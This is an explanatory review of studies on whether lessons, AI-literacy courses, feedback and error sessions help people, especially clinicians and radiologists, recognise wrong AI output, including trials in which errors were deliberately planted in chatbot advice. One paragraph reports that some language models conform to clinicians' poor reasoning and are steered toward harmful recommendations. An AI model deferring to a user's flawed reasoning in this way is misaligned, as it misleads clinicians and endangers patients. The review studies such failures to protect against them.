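| | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
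|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and on-screen recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the road images, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Participants who had lessons pressed the button to use the software's answer on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for people without lessons, so they had not simply become suspicious of the software.

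Every participant, taught or not, first read a card giving the software's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image, so the lessons seem to have added something to the written information. But the lessons also gave people practice at finding traffic lights, which could have helped by itself. Another group practised with feedback on cases that a different algorithm had chosen, never saw descriptions, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two trained groups has a standard error of about 1.9, so it isn't clear that the descriptions helped.

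The lessons did not help participants with the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI knew far more than the participants, and because its explanations often included statements of uncertainty, so people could already tell when to doubt it. The gap in knowledge matters because people can recognise an error without being able to correct it. Someone who knows only that the AI chose wrongly among four options has a one in three chance of guessing the right answer.

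Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, found a similar limit with 225 crowdworkers and a simulated AI. Some participants saw a warning whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. When the AI confused two species of woodpecker, people who saw no warning often accepted its answer, while those who saw one did about as well as people working without the AI. Warnings about short hotel reviews, or reviews with many exclamation marks, did not help people judge whether those reviews were fake. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know what to do once they learned the AI was probably wrong.

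The warnings' overall benefit was also uncertain, since people who received them did not do significantly better in any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without warnings. Radiologists should be better able than these crowdworkers to use a warning because they can usually read the image themselves, but this might not be true of clinicians using AI outside their own specialty.

### Coverage and error ratio

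In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated three possible reasons why lessons failed on the exam questions: GPT-3.5's errors might not have formed patterns, the software might have described the patterns badly, or the researchers might have measured the wrong outcome.

They judged whether a group of cases was worth teaching by two measures:

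coverage = the AI's errors in the group ÷ all its errors

error ratio = the AI's errors in the group ÷ its correct answers in the group

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 50 wrong. The table shows three imaginary groups, which can overlap.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays taken at the bedside | 20 | 40 | 40% | 0.50 |
| X-rays of children | 4 | 2 | 8% | 2.00 |
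| Patients over 60 | 35 | 565 | 70% | 0.06 |

The last group includes most of the errors, but a warning about patients over 60 would hardly help, because the AI is nearly as reliable on them as on everyone else. On children it is usually wrong, but there are so few of them that the lesson would prevent few errors. Bedside X-rays are the best candidate. A radiologist who double-checked all 60 would examine two correct outputs for every wrong one, compared with 16 for patients over 60. (This number is 1 divided by the error ratio.)

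Stringham and colleagues used an error ratio of 0.5 as their cutoff, meaning the AI gets at least one case in three wrong. They point out that a lower cutoff might be appropriate in medicine.

Patterns existed by this standard. GPT-3.5 reached the cutoff in every MMLU mathematics subject examined, and in two health subjects that contained 36.7% of its errors on health questions. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 reached the cutoff in five skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o reached it in only one skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. A course on GPT-4o would therefore have had less to teach and would have left students less prepared for the model's remaining errors.

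### Why the automatic descriptions were vague

Stringham and colleagues next checked whether software could rediscover the patterns they had found. A language model graded each generated description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its grades agreed closely with a person's. Descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm averaged between 2.4 and 3.25, depending on the questions and the AI. A simpler method, giving GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common, scored higher in five of seven comparisons.

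For example, the algorithm's description for abstract algebra was about complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning. This would fit almost any hard mathematics question, so a learner couldn't use it to tell algebra from subjects where the AI did better.

Part of the problem may arise when the algorithm groups the cases, before the language model describes them. Cases with similar embeddings don't necessarily belong to one topic that a person would recognise, and a description of a mixed group has to be vague. Mozannar and colleagues tested their algorithm on data with planted regions of high and low accuracy. The regions it found overlapped only slightly with the planted ones, scoring 0.02 to 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

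But vague or misplaced patterns can't fully explain the failure on exam questions. In that test with planted regions, the algorithm scored highest on exam questions and lowest on road images, the task on which lessons later helped.

### Predicting errors as a measure of learning

The third possibility was that people had learned something their exam scores didn't reveal. Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could predict the model's errors without having to answer the questions themselves. They recruited 20 people, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends, after a pilot in which few crowdworkers had understood the task.

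For each of 20 exam questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses that Mozannar and colleagues had used, practised applying them with feedback, and went through the same 20 questions again in a different order.

Eighteen of the 20 subjects improved. The average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and statistically significant (p = 0.0009), but results varied greatly between subjects.

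| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants seem to have applied some lessons too widely. They learned from one description that the model did well on sociology questions, and apparently put moral scenarios in the same category, although the model did badly on those. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. A lesson about an AI's strengths can therefore increase over-reliance if learners misjudge where it applies.

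The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice. But that can't easily explain the differences between subjects. All but one of the subjects that improved appeared in the descriptions, and none of the four that got worse did.

A bigger difficulty is how answers were scored. Five of each participant's 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the correct response to these was apparently "uncertain". Participants could not have known this before learning the descriptions, and their accuracy on these questions rose from 0% to 63%, which alone would add about 16 percentage points to their overall score. The average gain was 11 points for participants with a graduate-level background in computer science and 20 for the others. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect people learning which questions the lessons covered,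 which is useful but different from anticipating errors.

Even so, it helps to measure how well clinicians predict the AI's errors, alongside their final decisions, because this can show where training fails. Clinicians who can't predict the errors after a course haven't learned the patterns. If they can predict them but still make the same mistakes with patients, they may be unable to correct the errors, or may not act on what they know. Mozannar and colleagues saw signs of this last problem in their 2021 experiment, where even workers who had written the right lessons often didn't follow them.

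A good prediction score isn't enough by itself. Participants decided in advance whether to consult the AI, but radiology software may run on every image, whether or not the radiologist wants it to. The radiologist then has to judge a particular output, and knowing the AI's error patterns only helps them estimate how likely that output is to be wrong.

### Finding errors without finding a pattern

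*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested what happens when people examine an AI's errors but get no description of where they occur. In the study, 234 crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI gave its verdict and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Participants judged ten reviews with its help, then most of them did eight "debugging" tasks, in which they corrected misleading highlights, decided whether the AI was right and received feedback. A control group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary cases, without feedback. Everyone then judged ten more.

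He and colleagues expected debugging to make people rely on the AI more appropriately. It did not.

| Participants who did the debugging tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with AI | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Relative AI reliance (accepting right advice) | 38% | 30% |
| Relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) | 64% | 61% |

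Before debugging, participants rejected wrong advice 64% of the time and right advice 62% of the time, so they hardly distinguished the two. Afterwards, they rejected wrong advice 61% of the time and right advice 70% of the time. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but the changes did not differ significantly between the debugging groups and the control group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debugging didn't help much, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

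He and colleagues offer several explanations. Participants may have formed a bad impression of the AI from its early mistakes, since the drop in reliance was clearest in the group that saw wrong advice first. They also underestimated the AI, guessing it was right on about six reviews in ten when it was right on eight, and thought they did better than it did. The task was hard, and some paid workers may not have had the patience to learn from it.

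Debugging can't be the only reason participants had a low opinion of the AI, because they had already guessed beforehand that it would be right about six times in ten. The choice of cases probably mattered more. The AI was wrong on half of the debugging tasks but only a fifth of the others, and the researchers chose at random which advice would be right. Participants could learn that the AI and its highlights were sometimes wrong, but not which reviews to be careful with. A clinical session built from an arbitrary collection of errors could have the same weakness.

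### Which clinical errors would be worth teaching?

A failure pattern has to be common enough to matter, recognisable to someone who doesn't know the right answer, and stable enough to still hold after the course. Cabrera and colleagues add that the description should be simple and tell users what to do.

Screening mammography shows why clinicians need to be able to recognise when an AI's error pattern applies. Misses by Lunit's software were linked to dense breasts and to tumours under two centimetres. Radiologists can see that a breast is dense before deciding how far to trust the software. But knowing that the software misses small tumours doesn't help them choose which images to search, because they have to find a tumour before they know it is small.

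Frequency is a harder condition to meet. In the Norwegian screening data, about one in 1,000 examinations that the software labelled negative involved a cancer. Even if misses were ten times as common in some recognisable group, the software would still be right about 99% of the time in that group. The error ratio would be about 0.01, far below the cutoff that Stringham and colleagues used. Such a pattern could still be worth teaching if clinicians only had to look longer at those images.

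Radiologists might also learn which makes of scanner an AI handles poorly, because they can know the make before reading the image. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google system on images from 45,602 women in the UK. On images from Siemens machines, replacing the second human reader with the AI lowered the share of cancers found by 5.7 percentage points. Fewer than 1% of the AI's training images came from Siemens machines, so a real weakness is plausible. But the estimate is based on 35 cancers, and its confidence interval runs from a 14-point loss to no loss. The pattern also might not last, since Warren and colleagues cite a case in which an upgrade to a manufacturer's X-ray software changed an AI's performance.

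Errors by language models are difficult to teach in this way. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal for reviewing clinical AI failures, notes that these errors can depend on the model's version and settings, the prompt and hidden instructions, and may be hard to reproduce. An error that a trainer demonstrates might not recur when a clinician words the question differently.

Some tendencies of a particular model may be more predictable than its individual mistakes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that clinicians who share poor reasoning with a language model can steer it towards harmful errors. Clinicians usually don't know when their reasoning is poor, so they can't reserve their caution for those cases, but they can follow a rule every time. For models that conform readily to the user, the paper recommends that clinicians ask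 for the model's list of possible diagnoses before giving it their own opinion. For models that aren't easily swayed by the user, it recommends treating the answer as a separate second opinion.

### What clinicians learn about their AI's weaknesses

Ordinary onboarding often aims to teach staff how to use an AI rather than how it goes wrong. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a study of a Swedish hospital, staff said training should cover what the AI is for, when to use it and which buttons to press. Researchers can even leave out failures deliberately when they introduce an AI to participants. Before the experiment in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists and trainees saw five examples of the AI correctly finding a brain aneurysm, partly to build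 their trust in it.

Clinicians may learn an AI's error patterns by using it. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said they had learned where their chest X-ray software often went wrong and rechecked those findings more carefully. Nobody tested whether they were right. Experience is also likely to teach them more about false marks than about missed disease.

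Seeing an AI make errors can also lower people's trust in it without teaching them the pattern of those errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students trusted an imperfect AI less after working with its output, but still tended to follow its diagnoses, including some that were wrong. The paper recommends exposing clinicians to imperfect AI so that they learn its strengths and weaknesses.

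The closest thing to a clinical test is a study by Warren and colleagues. Before it began, 22 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme went through 100 training cases that included the AI's decision and the true outcome. The readers then worked in pairs to settle 8,732 cases, mostly ones on which the original human reader had disagreed with a colleague or the AI. Afterwards, 21 of them answered a survey about when the AI was unreliable. Twelve said it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, which are often harmless), and twelve mentioned women who had earlier mammograms for comparison. Six gave both answers.

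The weakness with earlier mammograms fits a known limitation of the AI, which didn't analyse them. It is easy to recognise and will remain until the developer changes the system. But the survey can't show whether the readers learned about it from the training cases, the thousands of later cases or what they already knew about the software. The training's effect on their decisions is also unknown, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

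Knowing about this limitation may have led the readers to dismiss some correct warnings. They correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 occasions when it recommended recalling a woman without cancer. But they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or whose cancer was found later. Of those 93, 75% had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the cases that the readers settled in the AI part of the study. The readers may have seen no change since the earlier images, or they may have discounted the AI's advice because they knew it hadn't been given them. Among the 84 women for whom the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36, which gave the readers good reason to reject its advice. In 24 others, however, it had marked only the cancer. A lesson about earlier mammograms would therefore need to include cases like these 24, so that readers learn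 to check the AI's marks against the earlier images instead of dismissing the marks.

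## Do AI-literacy courses protect clinicians from wrong AI advice?

No published trial appears to have given an AI-literacy course to some clinicians but not others and then tested both groups on wrong AI output. The closest evidence comes from 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course. Wrong advice from a language model still lowered their diagnostic scores considerably, and nobody knows whether they would have done worse without the course.

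An AI-literacy course covers AI in general, so it should remain useful when a hospital replaces its software, whereas lessons on one system's failure patterns may not. But clinicians who take such a course have to work out for themselves where a particular system is weak.

### What the courses contain

According to *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, frameworks for teaching radiologists about AI mostly cover the same topics: basic machine learning, how to appraise an AI product, the strengths and limits of algorithms, biased data, and appropriate reliance on AI in patient care. One three-day programme for radiology residents combined lectures, laboratory sessions and discussions with experts. A resident could learn a lot from such a programme, including why AI makes mistakes, without having to decide whether a particular output was wrong.

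The course in Pakistan was about language models and was more practical. It covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and colleagues. LUMS says the 20 hours of training in a sister trial included how to recognise when the AI is wrong.

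AI-literacy training could mean a lecture on typical errors or hours of practice at catching them. According to its registry entry, LUMS's trial *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* required at least ten hours of instruction, including hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content. Physicians who practise with a language model will probably encounter some errors, but this is failure-exposure training only if they find out that the answers were wrong, which the trial did not require.

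Shorter courses have room for little more than a warning. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute recorded course that introduced uses of AI in diagnosis, treatment and triage, with brief segments on privacy and account settings. It included an instruction for physicians to evaluate the AI's output and reasoning carefully before accepting them. Skitka's flight experiments tested a similar plain instruction to check, and it made no significant difference.

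Many clinicians have had no AI course. In surveys cited by the radiology review, only 10.3% of 136 imaging professionals and students from 25 countries had received formal AI training, and 84.5% of 155 Turkish radiology residents had received none.

European law has given hospitals a reason to offer courses but leaves the content largely to them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. This duty took effect in February 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed replacing it with encouragement of such training by the Commission and national governments. The proposal kept a separate rule that organisations must assign oversight of high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices, to people with the necessary competence and training. Under the Act, these overseers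 also need to be aware of automation bias, but they are not required to practise on wrong output.

### What researchers measure afterwards

Most evaluations of these courses rely on participants' own ratings. The radiology review compares seven curricula, frameworks and earlier reviews, and most of the outcomes are self-rated confidence or satisfaction. After the three-day programme, for example, residents reported more confidence in their AI knowledge, and 75% said the content applied to their work. None of the seven entries lists decisions made with wrong AI advice as an outcome.

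A broader review, *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* (Morales-Cevallos, Ma Lam and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. It classified 29 studies by their main focus. Sixteen focused on skill development, five on engagement, and only eight on performance, such as accuracy in reading images. Even those eight may not all be relevant, because the review combines courses about AI with courses that use AI to teach radiology. About 86% of the 29 studies reported positive results, but this is less impressive than it sounds because people usually say they feel more confident about a subject after spending a few days learning about it.

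Confidence could even be a misleading measure. A radiologist who feels well prepared to work with AI may check its output less, and a course that showed clinicians how hard AI errors are to spot might lower their confidence.

Tests of clinical skill are an improvement, but they don't necessarily measure protection from errors either. Qunaibi and colleagues tested 326 physicians from 39 countries before and after the 90-minute course. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6% to 59%. But the physicians took the first test without AI and could use GPT-4 in the second, so access to GPT-4 could account for the whole gain. Ruling that out would have required a group that had GPT-4 without the course. Qunaibi and colleagues considered an untrained group impractical because the course was the participants' main incentive to take part.

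The physicians also became more confident in the accuracy of AI. This may have been justified, given how much better they did with it, but greater confidence could also make someone more likely to accept a wrong answer. The study was not designed to test that with planted errors.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with a study of 185 second-year medical students. The students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on a practice case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for 94. Of the 91 students whose accuracy changed, 29% did worse, shortly after hearing about the limits of AI.

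Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than unchanged students did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student can correctly report that the chatbot changed their mind without saying whether the change was for the better. The fact that 26 students got worse is stronger evidence, though there was no untrained group to compare them with. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a teacher-led debriefing. If it showed those 26 students how the chatbot had misled them, the exercise would become failure-exposure training for them.

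Research on schoolchildren supports judging courses by their effect on behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a chatbot for a science task, at least in the short term. The paper argues that evaluations should measure behaviour as well as collect self-reports, because AI literacy includes practical skills. Students may have the general skills to question an explanation and still not use them on a fluent, confident answer from a chatbot. The same could be true of doctors, who learn to question test results and colleagues' opinions long before they take a course on AI.

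### Trained physicians and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups and gave everyone 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. Physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary reference sources, or both. One group's recommendations were unmodified, while the other group's contained planted errors for three of the six patients. The researchers intended these errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by a trained doctor.

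LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration of the trial, explains the scoring. For each patient, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Each part earned points. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Unmodified advice on all six cases | Planted errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
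|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), and the preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the first. The trial was planned for 50 physicians, enough to detect a difference of eight points.

These averages understate how much damage a single error did. Both groups received unmodified advice on three of the cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole difference arose on the other three, where it would have been 28 points in the reasoning score and about 37 points in top-choice accuracy. (If the errors had also made physicians suspicious of the good advice, these estimates would be too high.)

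Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service for doctors, so many physicians also never saw the errors. The drop among those who did read the flawed recommendations was therefore probably even larger, at around 40 points in the reasoning score.

So physicians remain vulnerable to wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training, even when they can ignore the AI and consult other sources. The trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians' performance might have dropped twice as much, which would make the course very valuable. It might also have dropped by the same amount, or by less if the course taught participants to use and trust ChatGPT more.

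The scores also don't show how well physicians separated right advice from wrong. Calculating d′, a measure of that ability, would require knowing which recommendations each physician read and accepted.

Adding untrained physicians would not necessarily make the trial very large. If the course had halved the average damage, from 28 points to the observed 14, researchers would need about 60 physicians for an 80% chance of detecting that benefit, judging by the precision of this trial. These physicians would be split into four groups, trained or untrained and given good or flawed advice. If the damage without training were only 21 points, researchers would need about 240 physicians. They could probably use fewer if every clinician saw both right and wrong output and they analysed the two separately.

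Peking University Third Hospital's planned trial, *Large Language Model Assistance for Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians*, would test both access to a language model and training in its use against conventional ways of looking things up. But its stated aim is to improve clinical decisions overall, so a positive result could mean that trained physicians make better use of correct answers but are no better at rejecting wrong ones.

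### Automation bias or just bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that the planted-error trial doesn't show that physicians are especially inclined to defer to a machine. In their view, the effect resembles that of any inaccurate information about a patient, which generally worsens diagnoses whether it comes from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

The trial can't rule this out, because nobody in it received the same wrong recommendations under a colleague's name. Two findings give the objection some support. Breast-screening readers were better at resisting wrong opinions from an AI than from a colleague, and useless labels misled laypeople about an invented drug without any mention of AI.

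The study also had no group without advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the right advice physicians would otherwise have received. Some physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have had no better judgement to give up, because they could not have solved the case anyway.

The objection is less damaging to the practical conclusion. The physicians had other sources and about 12 minutes per case, and the errors were supposed to be ones a doctor could identify. Following wrong advice would harm patients just as much even if the doctors would have trusted a colleague equally.

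What a course should teach depends on why people follow wrong advice. If they follow it because it comes from a computer, it makes sense to explain how language models work and why they produce convincing errors. If they would follow any plausible suggestion, they may gain more from practice at checking a suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and test results, whatever its source. To help separate these explanations, a study could give some physicians the same flawed recommendations but attribute them to a colleague, and give others no recommendations.

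### What distrust would cost

A course could also protect physicians from wrong advice by discouraging them from using language models at all. The sister trial suggests that they would then lose substantial help with diagnosis. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* randomly assigned 60 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had already had AI training, to work with or without GPT-4o. Both groups could use conventional resources and had 75 minutes for up to six cases.

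Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case, with no detectable difference in speed. Physicians who responded to a course by refusing to consult the model would have given up this gain.

The two trials aren't comparable enough to set that gain against the 14-point loss from planted errors and work out how often a model would have to be wrong before physicians were better off without it. Physicians with unmodified advice from the same model scored 84.9% in one trial and 71.4% in the other, so the cases, the participants or the way they received the advice must have differed.

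The gain also doesn't show that the training worked, since both groups had it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* nonetheless suggests that language models may help more when physicians also receive AI-literacy training. It contrasts recent results with those of an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which access to GPT-4 brought no significant benefit. Physicians in that trial, who had no special course, scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources.

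Training is only one possible reason for the contrast. Physicians in the earlier trial had much less to gain, since they scored 74% unaided, compared with 43% in Pakistan. The two trials also used different versions of the model, and their physicians may have differed in many other ways. Only random assignment to the course itself could isolate its effect.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians in Pakistan who used it. Some of this gap may be due to under-reliance. But the marking scheme also rewarded full lists of findings and next steps, which a language model produces easily and a doctor with ten minutes might not write down. The gap may therefore exaggerate how many good diagnoses the physicians rejected.

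Following the model every time would not have been best either. Physicians outperformed it in 31% of cases, and Qazi told LUMS that these involved red flags (warning signs of serious illness) and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. This may be a failure pattern that a course could teach, because a physician can notice a red flag before deciding how far to trust the model. It would first need testing on new cases, because it comes from a secondary analysis and a newer model might not have the same weakness.

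### Telling trained physicians which answers to doubt

A later trial by the same researchers, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy applied while the physician is using the AI. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians each judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases for every physician. One group saw only the recommendations. The other first learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, then saw a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each score was the average rating from three language models from different families.

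The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). So physicians could still improve after the AI training, and some of that improvement didn't require practising on more errors. But because everyone had received the training, we again can't tell from the trial how much the training helped.

The traffic light probably mattered more than the general accuracy figure, because only the traffic light could help physicians tell which recommendations were more doubtful than others. This is a guess, since the trial tested the two together. It is also unclear whether physicians examined the doubtful cases more carefully or just trusted the traffic light over ChatGPT. If they just trusted the light, they could be misled whenever the rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT and gave a wrong recommendation a green light. Clinicians would still need to catch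 those errors themselves, and a green light might make them less likely to check.

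## What do error sessions for radiologists consist of, and have they been tested?

In an error session, trainees read scans alongside an AI's output, some of it wrong, and then learn which outputs they should have rejected. Radiology educators have proposed several versions, but no published trial appears to have tested clinicians on new errors after a session with modern AI. The closest studies gave small groups of readers feedback on how they had used software, and those readers got no better at judging it. The evidence that feedback might still matter comes mainly from studies of students and online volunteers.

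### Libraries, teaching rounds and disagreements

In an article for the American College of Radiology (ACR), fourth-year medical student Alexandra Hodder proposed that hospitals keep libraries of AI misinterpretations alongside their ordinary teaching files. At teaching rounds on subdural haematomas (bleeding between the brain and the skull), residents would review scans that the hospital's AI had flagged for haemorrhage, say whether they agreed with it, and explain why. Hodder expects this to sharpen pattern recognition and expose residents to more cases than one-to-one teaching can. Her proposal is not College policy, and the article offers no data.

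The library on its own only shows residents examples, whereas in the rounds they have to decide whether each flag is correct, because some of the flagged scans do show a bleed. But a set of flagged scans can never include a bleed that the AI missed, and the Berlin experiments suggest that practice on false flags would not prepare residents for misses. Adding unflagged scans, a few of them with bleeds, would fix this.

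Calls for similar training followed in 2026. A study led by Pesapane, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, recommends training on common AI failure modes and teaching with cases where radiologist and AI disagree. The study tested whether heatmaps showing where the AI had "looked" would protect six breast radiologists from wrong advice, not whether such training works.

In this study, the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's mammogram categories by one step. Radiologists followed the altered categories in 36.1% of cases when they saw the AI's category first. When they read the image first, they still abandoned a correct answer for the altered one in 33.9% of cases. This bears on how to run a session, because reading first, as Pesapane usually advises, seems to have offered little protection here.

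*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) provides a script for the discussion afterwards. The teacher states the disagreement between the learner and the AI, asks what each answer was based on, weighs the two, and has the learner decide and justify the decision. Nobody has evaluated the method. Heslin also notes that a disagreement doesn't mean either side has made an error, so a session needs cases with a known answer.

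### One case from start to finish

Suppose a hospital runs a session with 20 head CT scans. In one case, a 74-year-old man who takes blood thinners fell two weeks ago and has become confused. A resident would work through it in five steps:

1. **Unaided read.** The resident looks at the scan and the history, then records whether there is a bleed, where it is, and how sure they are from 0 to 100.
2. **AI output.** The resident sees that the software has flagged nothing.
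3. **Commitment.** The resident records a final answer and a new confidence rating, and can't change either afterwards.
4. **Reveal.** The trainer shows a later MRI scan, which confirms a subdural haematoma on the left. The software missed it.
5. **Discussion.** The residents go back to the CT and look for what could have warned them.

Fresh blood is brighter than brain tissue on CT, but it darkens over the following weeks and for a time looks much like the brain beside it. There is no bright crescent to see here, but there are other signs. The folds of the brain on the left stop short of the skull, and the structures in the middle have moved to the right.

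Those signs reveal the bleed, but the residents also need a cue for when to doubt the software. In this case the cue is the date of the fall, which they know before they look at the scan. Two of Heslin's questions help them recognise it: what information does the AI use, and what might it be missing? Software that analyses only the image doesn't have the patient's history. The hospital would have to check that its own product misses older bleeds more often, or the residents would learn a pattern that doesn't exist.

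A later case should show a similar patient, also two weeks after a fall, who has no bleed and whom the software correctly did not flag. Otherwise the residents might conclude that every such patient has a bleed. Other cases could include a harmless calcium deposit that the software flagged as blood, and several bleeds that it flagged correctly.

The two recorded answers tell the trainer what went wrong when the AI's output was incorrect.

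| Unaided answer | Final answer | What the trainer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The resident resisted the error; ask what evidence persuaded them |
| Right | Wrong | The AI's output led the resident astray |
| Wrong | Wrong | The resident would probably have missed it without AI, and may need more practice at reading scans |

Without the unaided read, the last two rows would look the same. The confidence ratings matter because an AI can change a reader's confidence without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed their category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. No group reread the images without AI, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from looking twice.

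If a hospital's software flags scans before anyone opens them, some cases should also begin with the AI's output. Otherwise, residents would practise a sequence they won't follow in clinical work.

### Feedback to radiologists

Radiologists already practise on test sets of mammograms with immediate feedback, as *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* describes. An error session adds an AI's output to this format. The question is whether the feedback then improves their judgement of the AI as well as their reading of the image.

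Training with feedback may not teach readers to recognize software errors. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, readers searched chest X-rays for small lung growths using an earlier generation of software, known as computer-aided detection. They received feedback after each batch but did not become better at telling the software's correct marks from its false ones. That software was much weaker than today's. Systems of the time found between 34% and 78% of small growths, depending on the study. Perhaps the software's false marks followed no pattern that a reader could learn.

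Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested another kind of feedback with a modern AI system in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*. Eight practising radiologists from the US, Turkey and Italy looked for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, with biopsy results as the standard. They first read 75 cases. For each case, they gave an unaided answer, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision.

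At least 30 days later, each radiologist saw a page showing their accuracy with and without the AI, the AI's accuracy, how often they had disagreed with it, and how many of their changes of mind had been correct. They had to answer a question about these figures to show they had read them. They then read 100 cases, 50 of them repeats, this time with the AI's answer visible from the start.

The feedback made no detectable difference to accuracy. On the 50 repeated cases, the radiologists using AI scored 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, while the AI alone scored 70.0%. Readers can also use the counts Chen and colleagues published to calculate how well the radiologists distinguished the AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

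| | Before feedback (75 cases) | After feedback (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 64 of 184 (35%) | 61 of 192 (32%) |
| Right AI answers rejected | 83 of 416 (20%) | 112 of 608 (18%) |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The radiologists remained poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They became very slightly less inclined to reject its answers, whether right or wrong. These figures combine all eight radiologists and compare sets of cases that only partly overlap, so small changes mean little.

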